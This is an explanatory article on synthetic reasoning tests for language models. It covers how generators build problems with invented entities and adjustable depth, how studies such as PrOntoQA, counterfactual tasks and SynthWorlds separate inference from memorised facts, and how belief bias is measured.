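# Synthetic Reasoning Tests for Language Models with Adjustable Difficulty and No Need for Memorised Facts

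## How a generated reasoning test works and why it is used

A generated reasoning test measures how well a language model draws conclusions from facts given in the problem. A computer program writes the problems and their answers, using fictitious people and things. Researchers call the program a generator and each problem an instance. All the instances that one set of rules can produce form a problem family.

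A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text a user gives it is called the prompt. Training adjusts the network's billions of numerical weights until it predicts a huge body of text well. This also stores many facts in the weights, such as the capital of Norway and the plot of Hamlet. These facts are the model's parametric knowledge, as distinct from the facts in the prompt. Models often do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, which are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought. The usual training method, as Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo explain in *Reasoning Core* (2025), is to reward the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

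### What an ordinary score leaves open

Most models can give Mozart's date of birth. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that when a fact is in the training data, nobody can tell from a right answer whether the model deduced it, retrieved it from a document or recalled it. Making the question more elaborate helps less than one might expect.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) contains about 25,000 questions that each require linking two to four facts from Wikipedia text. To answer "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", a model needs to find that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Each question comes with twenty paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. To make the relevant ones indispensable, the team trained strong models of the day to answer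 the single-step questions with the paragraph removed, and discarded those the models could still answer, though in practice they applied this filter only to the first step of a pair. A model trained to answer the finished questions without any paragraphs scored 4.6 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

By 2025 the filter no longer stopped models from answering some questions without documents. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.3-70B on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. It scored 26.1 with no documents and 48.6 with the best document-retrieval system they tried. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites the no-documents score as a sign of how hand-made test sets age. MuSiQue is one of the harder sets to answer without documents. On HotpotQA, an older collection of the same type, Llama-3.3-70B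 scored 47.3 without them, and *GRASP* (2026) describes the same contrast between the two sets for Google's Gemini.

A score with the facts withheld is a closed-book baseline, and it needs careful interpretation because a model could reach the right answer in several ways. It might remember separate facts about Billy Giles, Belfast and Northern Ireland and chain them, which is reasoning. It might have seen the whole answer somewhere, or it might guess pounds because the name sounds British. The score of 26.1 doesn't separate these cases. Neither does the 48.6, which also depends on reading the supplied facts.

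Generated tests use made-up facts, so there is no need to search for true facts that models happen not to know.

### Building one problem

Generators differ in detail, but most follow much the same routine. *MindTopo* (2026), a recent test of spatial reasoning, gives a compact version: sample a state, render it, derive the answer from the state, and export the problem only if it passes the checks. With scoring added, that makes five steps. A very small problem is enough to follow them:

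> Every wumpus is a dax. No dax is red. Pim is a wumpus. Is Pim red?

The generator first samples a formal structure, which it later uses to produce both the English text and the answer. Here the structure consists of three logical statements: wumpus(x) → dax(x), dax(x) → not red(x), and wumpus(Pim). The generator randomly chooses how the categories link and what they are called. Other generators use a family tree, or a simulated house with people carrying objects around.

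Then a solver, a conventional program with no language model in it, computes the answer. It starts from wumpus(Pim), applies the rule about wumpuses to get dax(Pim), and applies the rule about daxes to get not red(Pim), so the answer is no. The shortest derivation took two inferences, and the second needed the result of the first, so the instance has a reasoning depth of two.

Rendering turns the structure into sentences. The simplest method uses a template for each type of statement, such as "Every A is a B". The generator may shuffle the sentences or add a distractor, such as "Every lorp is green", that doesn't affect the answer. Template text is dull, but it states the structure accurately. Gong and colleagues tried having Llama-3.3-70B write the articles about their invented characters, found factual errors, and went back to templates.

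The fourth step is to check that the instance is well-posed and that its depth label is correct. An instance is well-posed if its prompt determines exactly one answer, or a fully listed set of answers. If the generator had also drawn "Pim is red", the prompt would contradict itself. If it had left out "No dax is red", the prompt would not determine Pim's colour, unless the test counts whatever cannot be proved as false (the closed-world assumption), in which case the answer is still no. If it had added "Pim is a dax", the answer would be the same but the depth would drop to one, making the problem easier than its label indicates. Generators usually discard instances that are not well-posed, but some keep them and include the failure among the possible answers. For example, one of Lacombe and colleagues' equation problems asks for X2 but gives two equations that do not contain it, so the correct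 response is "Multiple solutions". Much of this checking requires only the problem's structure, so many generators do it before they render anything.

The last step is to score the reply. For Pim, a program looks for "no". A coin toss would get that right half the time, so one instance is weak evidence, and testers run hundreds with the answers balanced. When many different replies could be correct, the program can't just compare the reply with a stored answer. In *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), models must change the outcome of a formal argument, for example by adding a counter-argument. A program makes the proposed change, recomputes which claims survive, and accepts any change that produces the required outcome.

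To make the Pim problem harder, the researcher raises a difficulty parameter. Let n be the number of "every" statements between Pim's category and the statement about colour. The original has n = 1, and its depth is n + 1 = 2. At n = 3 the generator might produce this:

> Every wumpus is a dax. Every dax is a lorp. Every lorp is a fep. No fep is red. Pim is a wumpus. Is Pim red?

The solver now needs four inferences, and the text is two sentences longer. But the answer is "no" for any n, so a model that always replied "no" would score 100%. The generator therefore has to end half of its chains with "Every fep is red" instead.

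Other generators have their own versions of n. PhantomWiki uses a grammar to nest questions inside one another, producing questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" and much longer ones. Difficulty also depends on the relation, because the articles state only immediate family ties, so "nephew" takes two steps and "second cousin" five. *Reasoning Core*, a 2026 version of the Lacombe team's work, gives each generator a single decimal number that sets proof depth, number of variables or plan length, depending on the task. When that quantity must be a whole number, the program rounds at random, so a setting of 2.3 would give a depth of two in about 70% of instances and three in the rest.

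### From bAbI to tests made on demand

Generated reasoning tests are older than the language models they now test. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) released twenty small tasks under the name bAbI. They wrote a simulation resembling a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. The program prints the events as short sentences and tracks every object, so it can answer questions such as "Where is the football?" The first three tasks require one, two and three supporting statements to answer a question. Systems of that period learned each task from 1,000 example questions. An LSTM, then a standard network for text, averaged 49% accuracy. The team's best memory network averaged 93%, though its training data marked which statements mattered, and it scored only 36% on finding a route between rooms.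 The team also had a minor concern that systems might draw on knowledge from outside the tasks. They therefore published versions in Hindi and in scrambled English that no human could read, since a system learning from the tasks alone should do about equally well on all of them. Weston and colleagues described the tasks as a complement to real data, not a substitute for it.

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tests reasoning about family relationships. Its generator builds a random family tree, picks two relatives, and works backwards to a chain of k facts that implies how they are related. It then presents those facts as a story, using paraphrases collected from crowd workers. For example, a system told that Frank's father is Brett, Frank's brother is Boyd and Boyd's son is Jim must infer that Brett is Jim's grandfather. The names are drawn at random from a list of 300, so they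 give no clue to the answer. When the team trained systems on chains of two and three facts and tested them on chains of up to ten, every system's accuracy fell steadily as k increased. Crowd workers under time pressure scored 40–50% beyond k = 3, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right. Researchers still develop specialised systems for CLUTRR, but *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), which introduces one, ranks it below frontier reasoning models.

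CLUTRR's stories never state that a father's father is a grandfather, so the test-taker has to supply that rule. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, put the rules in the prompt too, and their RuleTaker data are the early work closest to the Pim example. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, and the model must decide whether Bob is green. The generator draws up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random, derives everything that follows from them, discards contradictory sets, and picks true and false statements at depths from 0 to 5. RoBERTa, a language model of the time, scored 97.6% at depth 5 after training on problems no deeper than 3. After training only at depth 0, where the prompt states the relevant fact outright, it scored 11.2% at depth 5, much worse than guessing. Presumably it had learned to treat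 whatever the prompt does not state as false, which gives the wrong answer when a statement has to be proved. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the model trained to depth 3 reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and left open whether this was "reasoning".

All three projects trained models on their own problems and then tested them on held-out ones. A present-day model has already been trained on text that may include any benchmark its developers could download. Any fixed set of questions carries that risk, whether a person or a program wrote it. Generating new questions reduces the risk, and this was possible early on because the bAbI and CLUTRR teams both published their generators. The main change in 2025 and 2026 was in how people used generators. Gong and colleagues create new fictional universes for each evaluation and average results over three of them, so that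 no result depends on one set of characters. The number of possible universes with n people grows roughly as 2^(n²) × c^n, where c counts the available jobs, hobbies and so on, so a repeat is very unlikely. Generating a universe of 100,000 people, with questions, takes about six minutes on eight processor cores. Deveci and colleagues provide a fixed set of 1,440 instances so that different groups can compare models on identical problems, and release the generators for anyone who wants new ones.

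The same generator and scoring program can also be used to train models, because the scores can serve as rewards. Deveci and colleagues used their generator to train a model with 4 billion weights, and its success rate on new instances rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. A high score may therefore come from a model that was trained on the same generator, or a very similar one, even if every test instance is new.

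### Three promises

A researcher who reports a score from one of these generators assumes that memorised facts don't help, that difficulty is controlled, and that the answer is certain. The construction gives some reason to believe each of these, since the facts are fictitious, a parameter sets the length of the reasoning chain, and a solver works out the answer. But it doesn't guarantee any of them. CLUTRR's families are invented, but a model still has to know what "grandfather" means. Deveci and colleagues say that their fifteen levels represent increasing structural richness, not calibrated difficulty. *Attention at Absolute Zero* identifies nine short CLUTRR stories in which the benchmark's own rules give two different relations between the same two people.

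## Making remembered facts useless to the test-taker

Pim and the wumpuses are invented, so a model can't have stored any facts about them. But solving the Pim problem still requires knowing what "every" and "no" mean, which a model also learned in training. "No reliance on parametric knowledge" therefore has to mean something narrower than using nothing learned in training, because no test would meet that standard.

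### Knowledge of entities and general knowledge

Some of a model's stored knowledge is about named entities (particular people, places, things and categories), such as the fact that Belfast is in Northern Ireland or that cats eat meat. The rest is general, such as word meanings, arithmetic, what a grandparent is and how to apply a rule to a case. The distinction is not sharp, since knowing that a cat is an animal is arguably part of knowing the word "cat". Generated tests are meant to exclude only the knowledge about entities.

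An exact definition has two conditions. Let Q be the question, F the facts in the prompt, G general knowledge, and E the model's stored knowledge about the entities.

- Sufficiency: F and G together determine the answer to Q.
- Independence: with F withheld, E makes no difference to the chance of a correct answer. In symbols, P(correct | Q, G, E) = P(correct | Q, G).

Suppose a prompt states that all cats are mammals and all mammals are warm-blooded, then asks whether cats are warm-blooded. This prompt meets the sufficiency condition but not independence, because a model could answer without reading the facts. If the prompt instead states that no mammal is warm-blooded, the facts still determine an answer, but independence fails again because stored knowledge suggests the wrong answer. Both conditions hold if wumpuses and daxes replace cats and mammals.

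In *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea. They call it knowledge orthogonality, meaning that the rules needed for a task should be independent of background knowledge, which may only aid the reasoning. They wrote 125 unusual rules by hand, with ten questions for each. Some rules define new mathematical operators in terms of familiar ones, and the team acknowledges that a model has to know ordinary mathematics to use them.

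A test's builder can reduce the general knowledge it requires and state what remains, but can't remove it entirely. If the builder added CLUTRR's unstated rule, "a father's father is a grandfather", to the prompt, the model would still have to understand "father" and "is". Symbols could replace the words, but the prompt would then have to explain the symbols. Even a complete list of definitions wouldn't give the model the skill of applying them. Suppose the prompt included the rule "if every A is a B, and x is an A, then x is a B". A model that couldn't already reason that way couldn't apply the rule to a particular case, because applying it takes the same skill.

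### From a right answer to inference

The case for these tests is a short argument:

1. The entities are new, so the model has stored nothing about them.
2. The prompt holds everything the answer requires.
3. Therefore, a model that answers correctly has inferred the answer.

Premise 1 can fail because invented names are often less new than they look. "Wumpus" comes from a 1970s computer game, and AI textbooks have long used it in examples. Reasoning problems about wumpuses have been on the public web since 2022, so later models have probably been trained on some. This matters little if the generator draws its facts at random. A wumpus may then be a dax in one problem and a lorp in the next, so there is no stable fact about wumpuses to remember.

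Tests that use fixed fictional worlds are more vulnerable to memorisation. Ma and colleagues took the settings for one of their five categories from 25 existing films, television series, anime and games, and put each world's rules in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 85.6% on these multiple-choice questions and 6.0% on the puzzle category. The high score could come from careful reading of the prompt or from knowledge of these worlds in the training data.

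Premise 2 is false as stated, because the prompt never contains the general knowledge needed to answer. It would be defensible to say that the prompt contains every necessary fact about the entities. A model that can infer perfectly well might still fail because its arithmetic or vocabulary is weak.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A model might guess, or exploit a statistical shortcut in how the generator builds problems. It might also have practised similar problems so often that it recognises the pattern even when the names are new. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that has seen three school-maths questions of some type and another that has seen 10,000. The next question may require real multi-step reasoning from the first model, while the second completes a familiar pattern by something like muscle memory.

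How serious the objection is depends on how one defines inference. A person who has practised on 10,000 equations still solves the next one. If a practised routine gives right answers to new problems at every depth, it is hard to say what ability is missing. A routine that fails when the problem gets longer or changes form is much weaker evidence of inference.

### Nonsense words and letters

The simplest way to keep a model from using remembered facts is to replace the nouns with made-up words. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, did this with 40 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, the premises are that all calculators are machines and all computers are calculators, and the conclusion is that some machines are not computers. The conclusion is true but doesn't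 follow, since the premises would still hold if every machine were a computer. A model that relies on remembered facts about machines will wrongly accept the argument. The nonsense version replaces calculators, machines and computers with blargs, zimons and glorps, so the model has no remembered facts that support the conclusion.

The weakness of nonsense words is that they make it obvious that a question is a logic exercise. A model may reason strictly about invented things like "blargs" and still reason carelessly about computers, so a good score on nonsense words doesn't guarantee a good score on ordinary text.

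Replacing the terms with letters, as in "All B are C", goes a step further. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that reduces each syllogism to its abstract structure before judging it, which substantially lowers how much believability affects the verdict. Another entry in the same competition, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), uses a language model only to translate the sentences into formal logic, and a theorem prover then decides whether the argument is valid. The prover doesn't draw on knowledge of the world, but the score then mostly measures how well the model translates.

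One drawback of letters is that they resemble textbook logic, which is common in models' training data. They also work badly for stories about families or moving objects, where solving the problem depends partly on what the words for relations and actions mean.

### PrOntoQA: true, false and fictional categories

Systems of invented categories allow longer chains of reasoning than a syllogism does. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, the best-known early generator of this type. The program builds a small ontology, which is a chain of three to ten categories where each is a subtype of the next and some have properties such as "not herbivorous". It puts an individual in one category and moves up the chain for one, three or five steps. Each step applies one "every" statement to the individual, as in the Pim problem. The program then writes the ontology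 in simple English and adds distractors and a statement for the model to label true or false.

Saparov and He compared three types of ontology. Fictional ones use invented names such as "wumpus", true ones use real categories in their real relations, and false ones put real names in random positions, as in "All mammals are cats". They ran 400 problems for each combination of settings, with eight worked examples before each question.

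Only one of the OpenAI models tested, text-davinci-002, beat chance. It did much better with true ontologies than with false or fictional ones, and its accuracy with true ones didn't drop between three steps and five. Apparently it used memorised facts about animals to skip steps. Without the help of those facts, it fell to chance on five-step problems that gave the sentences in the reverse of proof order. False ontologies were only slightly harder than fictional ones.

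The difference between true and fictional scores reflects how much stored facts help, and the difference between fictional and false scores reflects how much they hinder. They helped this model a lot and hindered it only a little. The size of the help is uncertain because the true problems came from just three hand-written hierarchies, so the eight worked examples probably often included the same hierarchy as the question. This would almost never happen with random ontologies.

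PrOntoQA also gives some direct evidence on whether correct answers come from inference. Its English is so regular that a program can translate a model's written steps back into logic and check each one. Across 48 experiments, the share of correct answers tracked the share of valid proofs fairly well when the check allowed skipped steps. In the five-step fictional problems, 93.2% of the steps were strictly valid. When a proof failed, the first misstep was most often a valid inference that led away from the goal. So the model could apply rules to invented categories but was bad at choosing which rule to apply.

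Those results come from a 2022 model. By late 2025, several models were close to perfect on Poddar and colleagues' much shorter arguments, including the nonsense versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 99.6%, and GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, averaged 99.5%.

### Disguising real material

Builders who want more realistic problems can start from real text and rename the entities. In the MuSiQue question about Billy Giles, they would rename Giles, Belfast and Northern Ireland. They would also have to rename the pound sterling, or a model could still guess it because it is a common currency. Even then, the remaining facts may identify the original entities. If the supporting article mentioned the shipyard that built the Titanic, for example, a model might recognise Belfast under its new name. Gu and colleagues' SYNTHWORLDS uses the comparison between real and renamed worlds as a measurement.

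Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSEVAL*, invent the facts as well and keep only how a model failed. They start with questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong in older test sets based on text, tables and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). For each failure, a language model records the step that went wrong and the feature of the input that caused the error. In one example, a model asked which subscription plan is cheaper per month compares a monthly price with a yearly one because the input mixes billing periods.

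GPT-5.2 then writes a new source about fictitious entities that contains the same trap, followed by an outline of the required reasoning and then the question. Two language-model reviewers discard items that are unanswerable, inconsistent or missing the intended trap. Of the 1,929 problems, 1,029 are made this way. The other 900 keep their real sources and depend by design on a fact the source leaves out, so they test memory as well as reasoning.

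To see what the invented sources contributed, Chen and colleagues generated a version of the set without them. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 13.9% to 59.7% on the text problems, but only from 55.0% to 61.8% on knowledge graphs and from 50.3% to 54.5% on tables. Chen and colleagues explain that fictitious entities stop models from answering from memory. That is plausible, but the two versions contain different questions, and human raters found that the version with real entities reproduced the intended trap slightly less often. Some of the 46-point rise on text may therefore come from easier problems. Testing models on both versions without the sources would help to show how much of the rise comes from memory.

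The low scores on the fictitious text problems also need careful interpretation. No model scored above 27.6%, although human raters judged 98% of the items answerable. The test counts only exact matches with the stored answer, so it may have rejected some correct replies because of their wording. A language model also wrote the stored answers, so they are less certain to be correct than answers from a solver.

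### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Instead of inventing entities, a builder can change the rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that models did well and altered one assumption in each. They called the altered versions counterfactual. The same general procedure should solve both versions, so a model that had learned the procedure should do about equally well on them. Here are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

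| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Usual score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set of three cards in the game SET | Number on the cards all the same or all different | Exactly two cards share a number | 100% | 61.0% |
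| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly true | Premises rewritten to be false | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would get about 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there.

A model might have missed the altered rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easy check for this. In base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding the rule can't explain most of its errors in addition. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This is to be expected if familiarity from training matters.

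GPT-4 still scored well above chance on most of the altered tasks, and its base-9 score rose to 88.4% with sixteen worked examples in the prompt, so the results don't show that it was only reciting. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in varying proportions.

The method's main weakness is that the altered task may be harder in itself. Base 11, for example, has an extra digit to handle. Musicians asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key often recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. The comparison may also understate the gap, because the web contains some examples of the altered tasks.

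Some later models do better with unfamiliar rules. On Ma and colleagues' altered ciphers, GPT-4o scored 42.8% and the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 82.8%. Small models can still fail badly. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two that were trained with rewards for correct answers. When the rules in the problem contradicted known facts, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written reasoning, the models reverted to the facts they remembered.

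### When stored beliefs get in the way

A model that rejects "All mammals are cats, Rex is a mammal, so Rex is a cat" may be unable to apply the rule, or it may be able to apply it but judge the argument by what it knows about cats instead. Psychologists have long studied this second error in people, who tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable. Researchers who study language models usually call it a content effect or belief bias.

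Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured it with 1,280 syllogisms, half of them with conclusions that are true in the real world. If A is accuracy, their content effect is

CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)].

The content effect measures how much the plausibility of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of whether an argument is valid, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (plausibility decides everything). When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, it recognised 97.3% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.9% of those with implausible ones. It recognised 97.1% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 90.8% of those with plausible ones. The average of these two gaps gives a content effect of 0.213. When the model reasoned step by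 step first, the effect fell to 0.014. For Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, it fell from 0.348 to 0.096.

The team also averaged each model's internal activations for arguments it classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. This gave a validity direction in the space of activations, and the same calculation for statements the model classified as true and false gave a truth direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two control concepts, the similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth direction to a model's activations could change its answer about whether an argument was valid. This is good evidence that what a model has learned about the world contributes to the errors, at least when the model answers immediately.

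Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, found a similar pattern in eleven models on six sets of problems, even with step-by-step prompting. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. The gap didn't widen with longer chains of reasoning, but it varied greatly with the form of the argument, from minimal for simple "if A then B" arguments to more than 30 percentage points for two forms that involve negation.

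They then asked each model, before it saw the reasoning task, whether a key statement was true in reality. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The extra question gives no help with the logic, so the improvement suggests that the models could already make many of the inferences they had been getting wrong. Putting the question and the task in a single prompt did not help, which is odd if the model only needs a reminder of the conflict. A control with an irrelevant first question would show whether the content of the question matters or just the extra turn.

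Poddar and colleagues' results show how easily researchers can mismeasure belief bias. They compared accuracy on "congruent" problems, where logic and plausibility agree, with accuracy on the rest. Twelve of fourteen models did better on the congruent problems, and the largest gap was 46.9 points, for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of that gap probably has nothing to do with belief. The team grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones, and its totals imply that 64 of the 82 congruent problems are invalid, compared with 20 of the other 78. A model that rejected every argument, whatever its content, would therefore score 78% on the congruent problems and 26% on the rest. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of valid arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by comparing valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid arguments only with other invalid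 ones.

The highest scores in Poddar and colleagues' table are more reliable, because a model with nearly perfect accuracy has little room for bias of any sort. Four models scored at least 99% overall, with gaps below 2 points.

The problem still appears on harder tasks. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 model-task combinations. Most of the models could describe the effect of the new evidence correctly but still gave the biased verdict. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, but written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent it. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step answers limited to 512 tokens often inherited the bias and gave logical-looking arguments for the believable verdict.

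Contrary-to-fact rules therefore test both whether a model can draw an inference and whether it can set aside a belief. The second ability is worth testing because people do ask models to reason from assumptions that conflict with what the models have learned. But a low score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can't draw inferences. Comparing scores on only plausible and implausible content doesn't fully explain the gap either, because stored knowledge may raise the first score as well as lower the second. Adding a neutral version with invented words, like PrOntoQA's fictional ontologies, makes it possible to separate these two effects.

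### Checks before trusting a score

A closed-book baseline is easy to run. The builder removes the facts, keeps the question and any answer options, and tells the model to guess if it has to. On a yes/no test with balanced answers, the score should be about 50%. On other tests, the builder compares the score with that of a program that always gives the most common answer. A higher score means that something in the names, the wording or the model's memory reveals the answer. A score well below the guessing rate suggests that the model's stored beliefs lead it to wrong answers.

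Name swaps change only the names in a problem, for instance from real to invented or from one invented set to another, and keep its structure fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions of Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms 99.2% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B did so 92.1% of the time, but only because it rejected almost every syllogism, so agreement means little without accuracy for each set of names. Running the same names twice also helps, since some models change their answers at random.

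The organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 11, the competition with the syllogism entries, divide accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the content effect, so a system loses points if believability affects its answers (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). A single score is convenient for ranking, but a builder who wants to know why a model fails needs the accuracy and the content effect separately.

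A symbol-only version tests how much the words matter. In a syllogism, the builder replaces the nouns with letters. In a family story like CLUTRR's, the builder must also replace "father" with a symbol such as R and "grandfather" with S, and add the rule that two R links in a row make an S link. If a model does better with symbols, the original content was probably interfering. If it does worse, it may have been relying on learned facts about families, or the notation may be harder to process. Replacing R and S with nonsense words and stating the same rule in English can help separate those explanations.

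## Measuring how much remembered facts help: matched real and invented worlds

A model may do badly on a test with only invented entities because the inference is too hard or because it lacks the background knowledge it usually relies on. If a model has memorised that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that people there pay in pounds, it needs only one fact from a text about Billy Giles's death in Belfast. If all the names are invented, it has to find all three facts in the text. A high score is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model can do the task without remembered facts, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on them when the entities are real.

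To measure how much remembered facts help a model, a researcher can give it the same problem twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. The two versions have to match closely. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier benchmark, CofCA, used different questions for its real and invented halves, so differences between the questions could explain the whole performance gap it reported. SynthWorlds (Gu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) avoids this problem by deriving both versions from a single set of facts.

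### Two worlds from one set of facts

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triplets such as Ryan Reynolds → place of birth → Vancouver. Gu and colleagues start from entities with popular Wikipedia pages and follow the triplets to add neighbouring entities over eleven rounds. A few relations, such as "instance of", are so common that they would dominate the sample, so the researchers pick each relation with probability proportional to n^0.4, where n is the number of candidate facts that use it. If an entity has 100 facts that use one relation and one that uses another, the more common relation has an 86% chance of selection instead of 99%. They then keep only entities with at least 19 links to other entities in the final set.

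Next, a language model invents a new name for each entity, based on the entity's type and the new names of any entities it is named after or shares a name with. Vancouver becomes Metronis, and George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. Torioka would be a bad choice for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese. The program also adds 39 years to every date, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. It leaves out other numbers because a mountain 8,848 metres high would be recognisable as Everest even under a new name.

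A language model writes the invented pages first, and the program derives the real ones from them. This order matters because a model writing about Austria might add something it remembers about Vienna, whereas it has nothing to add about a country it has never heard of. It tags every name with an identifier, and a further step swaps in the real names. As a last check, the model tries to guess which real entity each invented page describes, having been told that the names are disguised, and the program discards every page it identifies. Each world ends up with 6,290 pages and about 161,000 facts. (The paper's introduction has 6,920 pages, but its statistics table and main text both have 6,290.)

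### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = score with real names − score with invented names.

Two tasks measure how much remembered facts help. One has 1,200 questions that each link two to four facts from different pages. For example, the answer to "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" is George Vancouver. The invented-world version replaces Reynolds with Derek Veylan, and its answer is Altheon Metronis. The table gives F1 scores for two models under four conditions.

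| Documents available | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | KA | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | KA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Searches alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All the needed pages, plus irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

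A single search helped in both worlds but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. The Vancouver question shows why this could happen. Neither version names the city, so a search on the invented version's wording may find Veylan's page but miss the page for Metronis. In the real version, the language models that the search system uses to index and match pages may already associate Ryan Reynolds with Vancouver. Even if the search misses Vancouver's page, the model being tested may remember whom the city is named after.

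Alternating searches with reasoning narrowed the gap relative to the closed-book condition by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini. This may be because the model can read Veylan's page, learn that he was born in Metronis and then search for Metronis. The retrieval figures fit this explanation. With one search, the top five results contained 56% of the needed pages in the real world and 45% in the invented one. When Gemini alternated searches with reasoning, the figures were 61% and 58%.

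When the model had all the needed pages, the gap disappeared or reversed, so much of the question-answering gap came from finding the facts. GPT-5-mini scored 24.4 after one search but 90.1 on the same questions once it had the right text, so failed inference was not the main cause of its low score. Models probably also used memory to fill in for pages the search missed, since Gemini still had a gap of 8.5 when retrieval was almost equally good in both worlds. Because every real page has an invented twin, a researcher could measure this effect by giving the model the twins of whatever pages the real-world search returned. Any gap that remained could not come from the search.

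In the other task, page navigation, an agent starts on one page and must reach another by clicking links, in at most 30 moves. There are 1,000 pairs of pages, and the median shortest route takes five clicks. When the agent saw only the links on each page, GPT-5-mini succeeded 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones, a gap of 31.0 points. Gemini's gap was 20.5 points. When the agent also saw the text of the pages, the gaps fell to 21.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.5 for Gemini, mostly because the agent succeeded more often in the invented world.

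Memory has a different use here, because the agent can't read a page until it gets there. In one run, the agent, either GPT-5-mini or Gemini, had to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area. It reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to Belgian geography, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When the agents could see only links, GPT-5-mini brought in at least one such unseen entity in 48% of its steps, and Gemini did so in 60%. Remembered facts thus helped them guess where unread pages might lead. The remaining navigation gap is therefore weak evidence that models reason worse about unfamiliar things, because they may reason equally well but have less information.

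### How closely the worlds match

The invented names are chosen to show what type of thing they refer to. An invented university still has a name that sounds like a university's, so that a model can use its general knowledge about universities in both worlds. These hints probably explain part of the 13–20% success rate in the invented world with links alone, since clicking at random would take at least 50 steps on average even for the easiest pairs.

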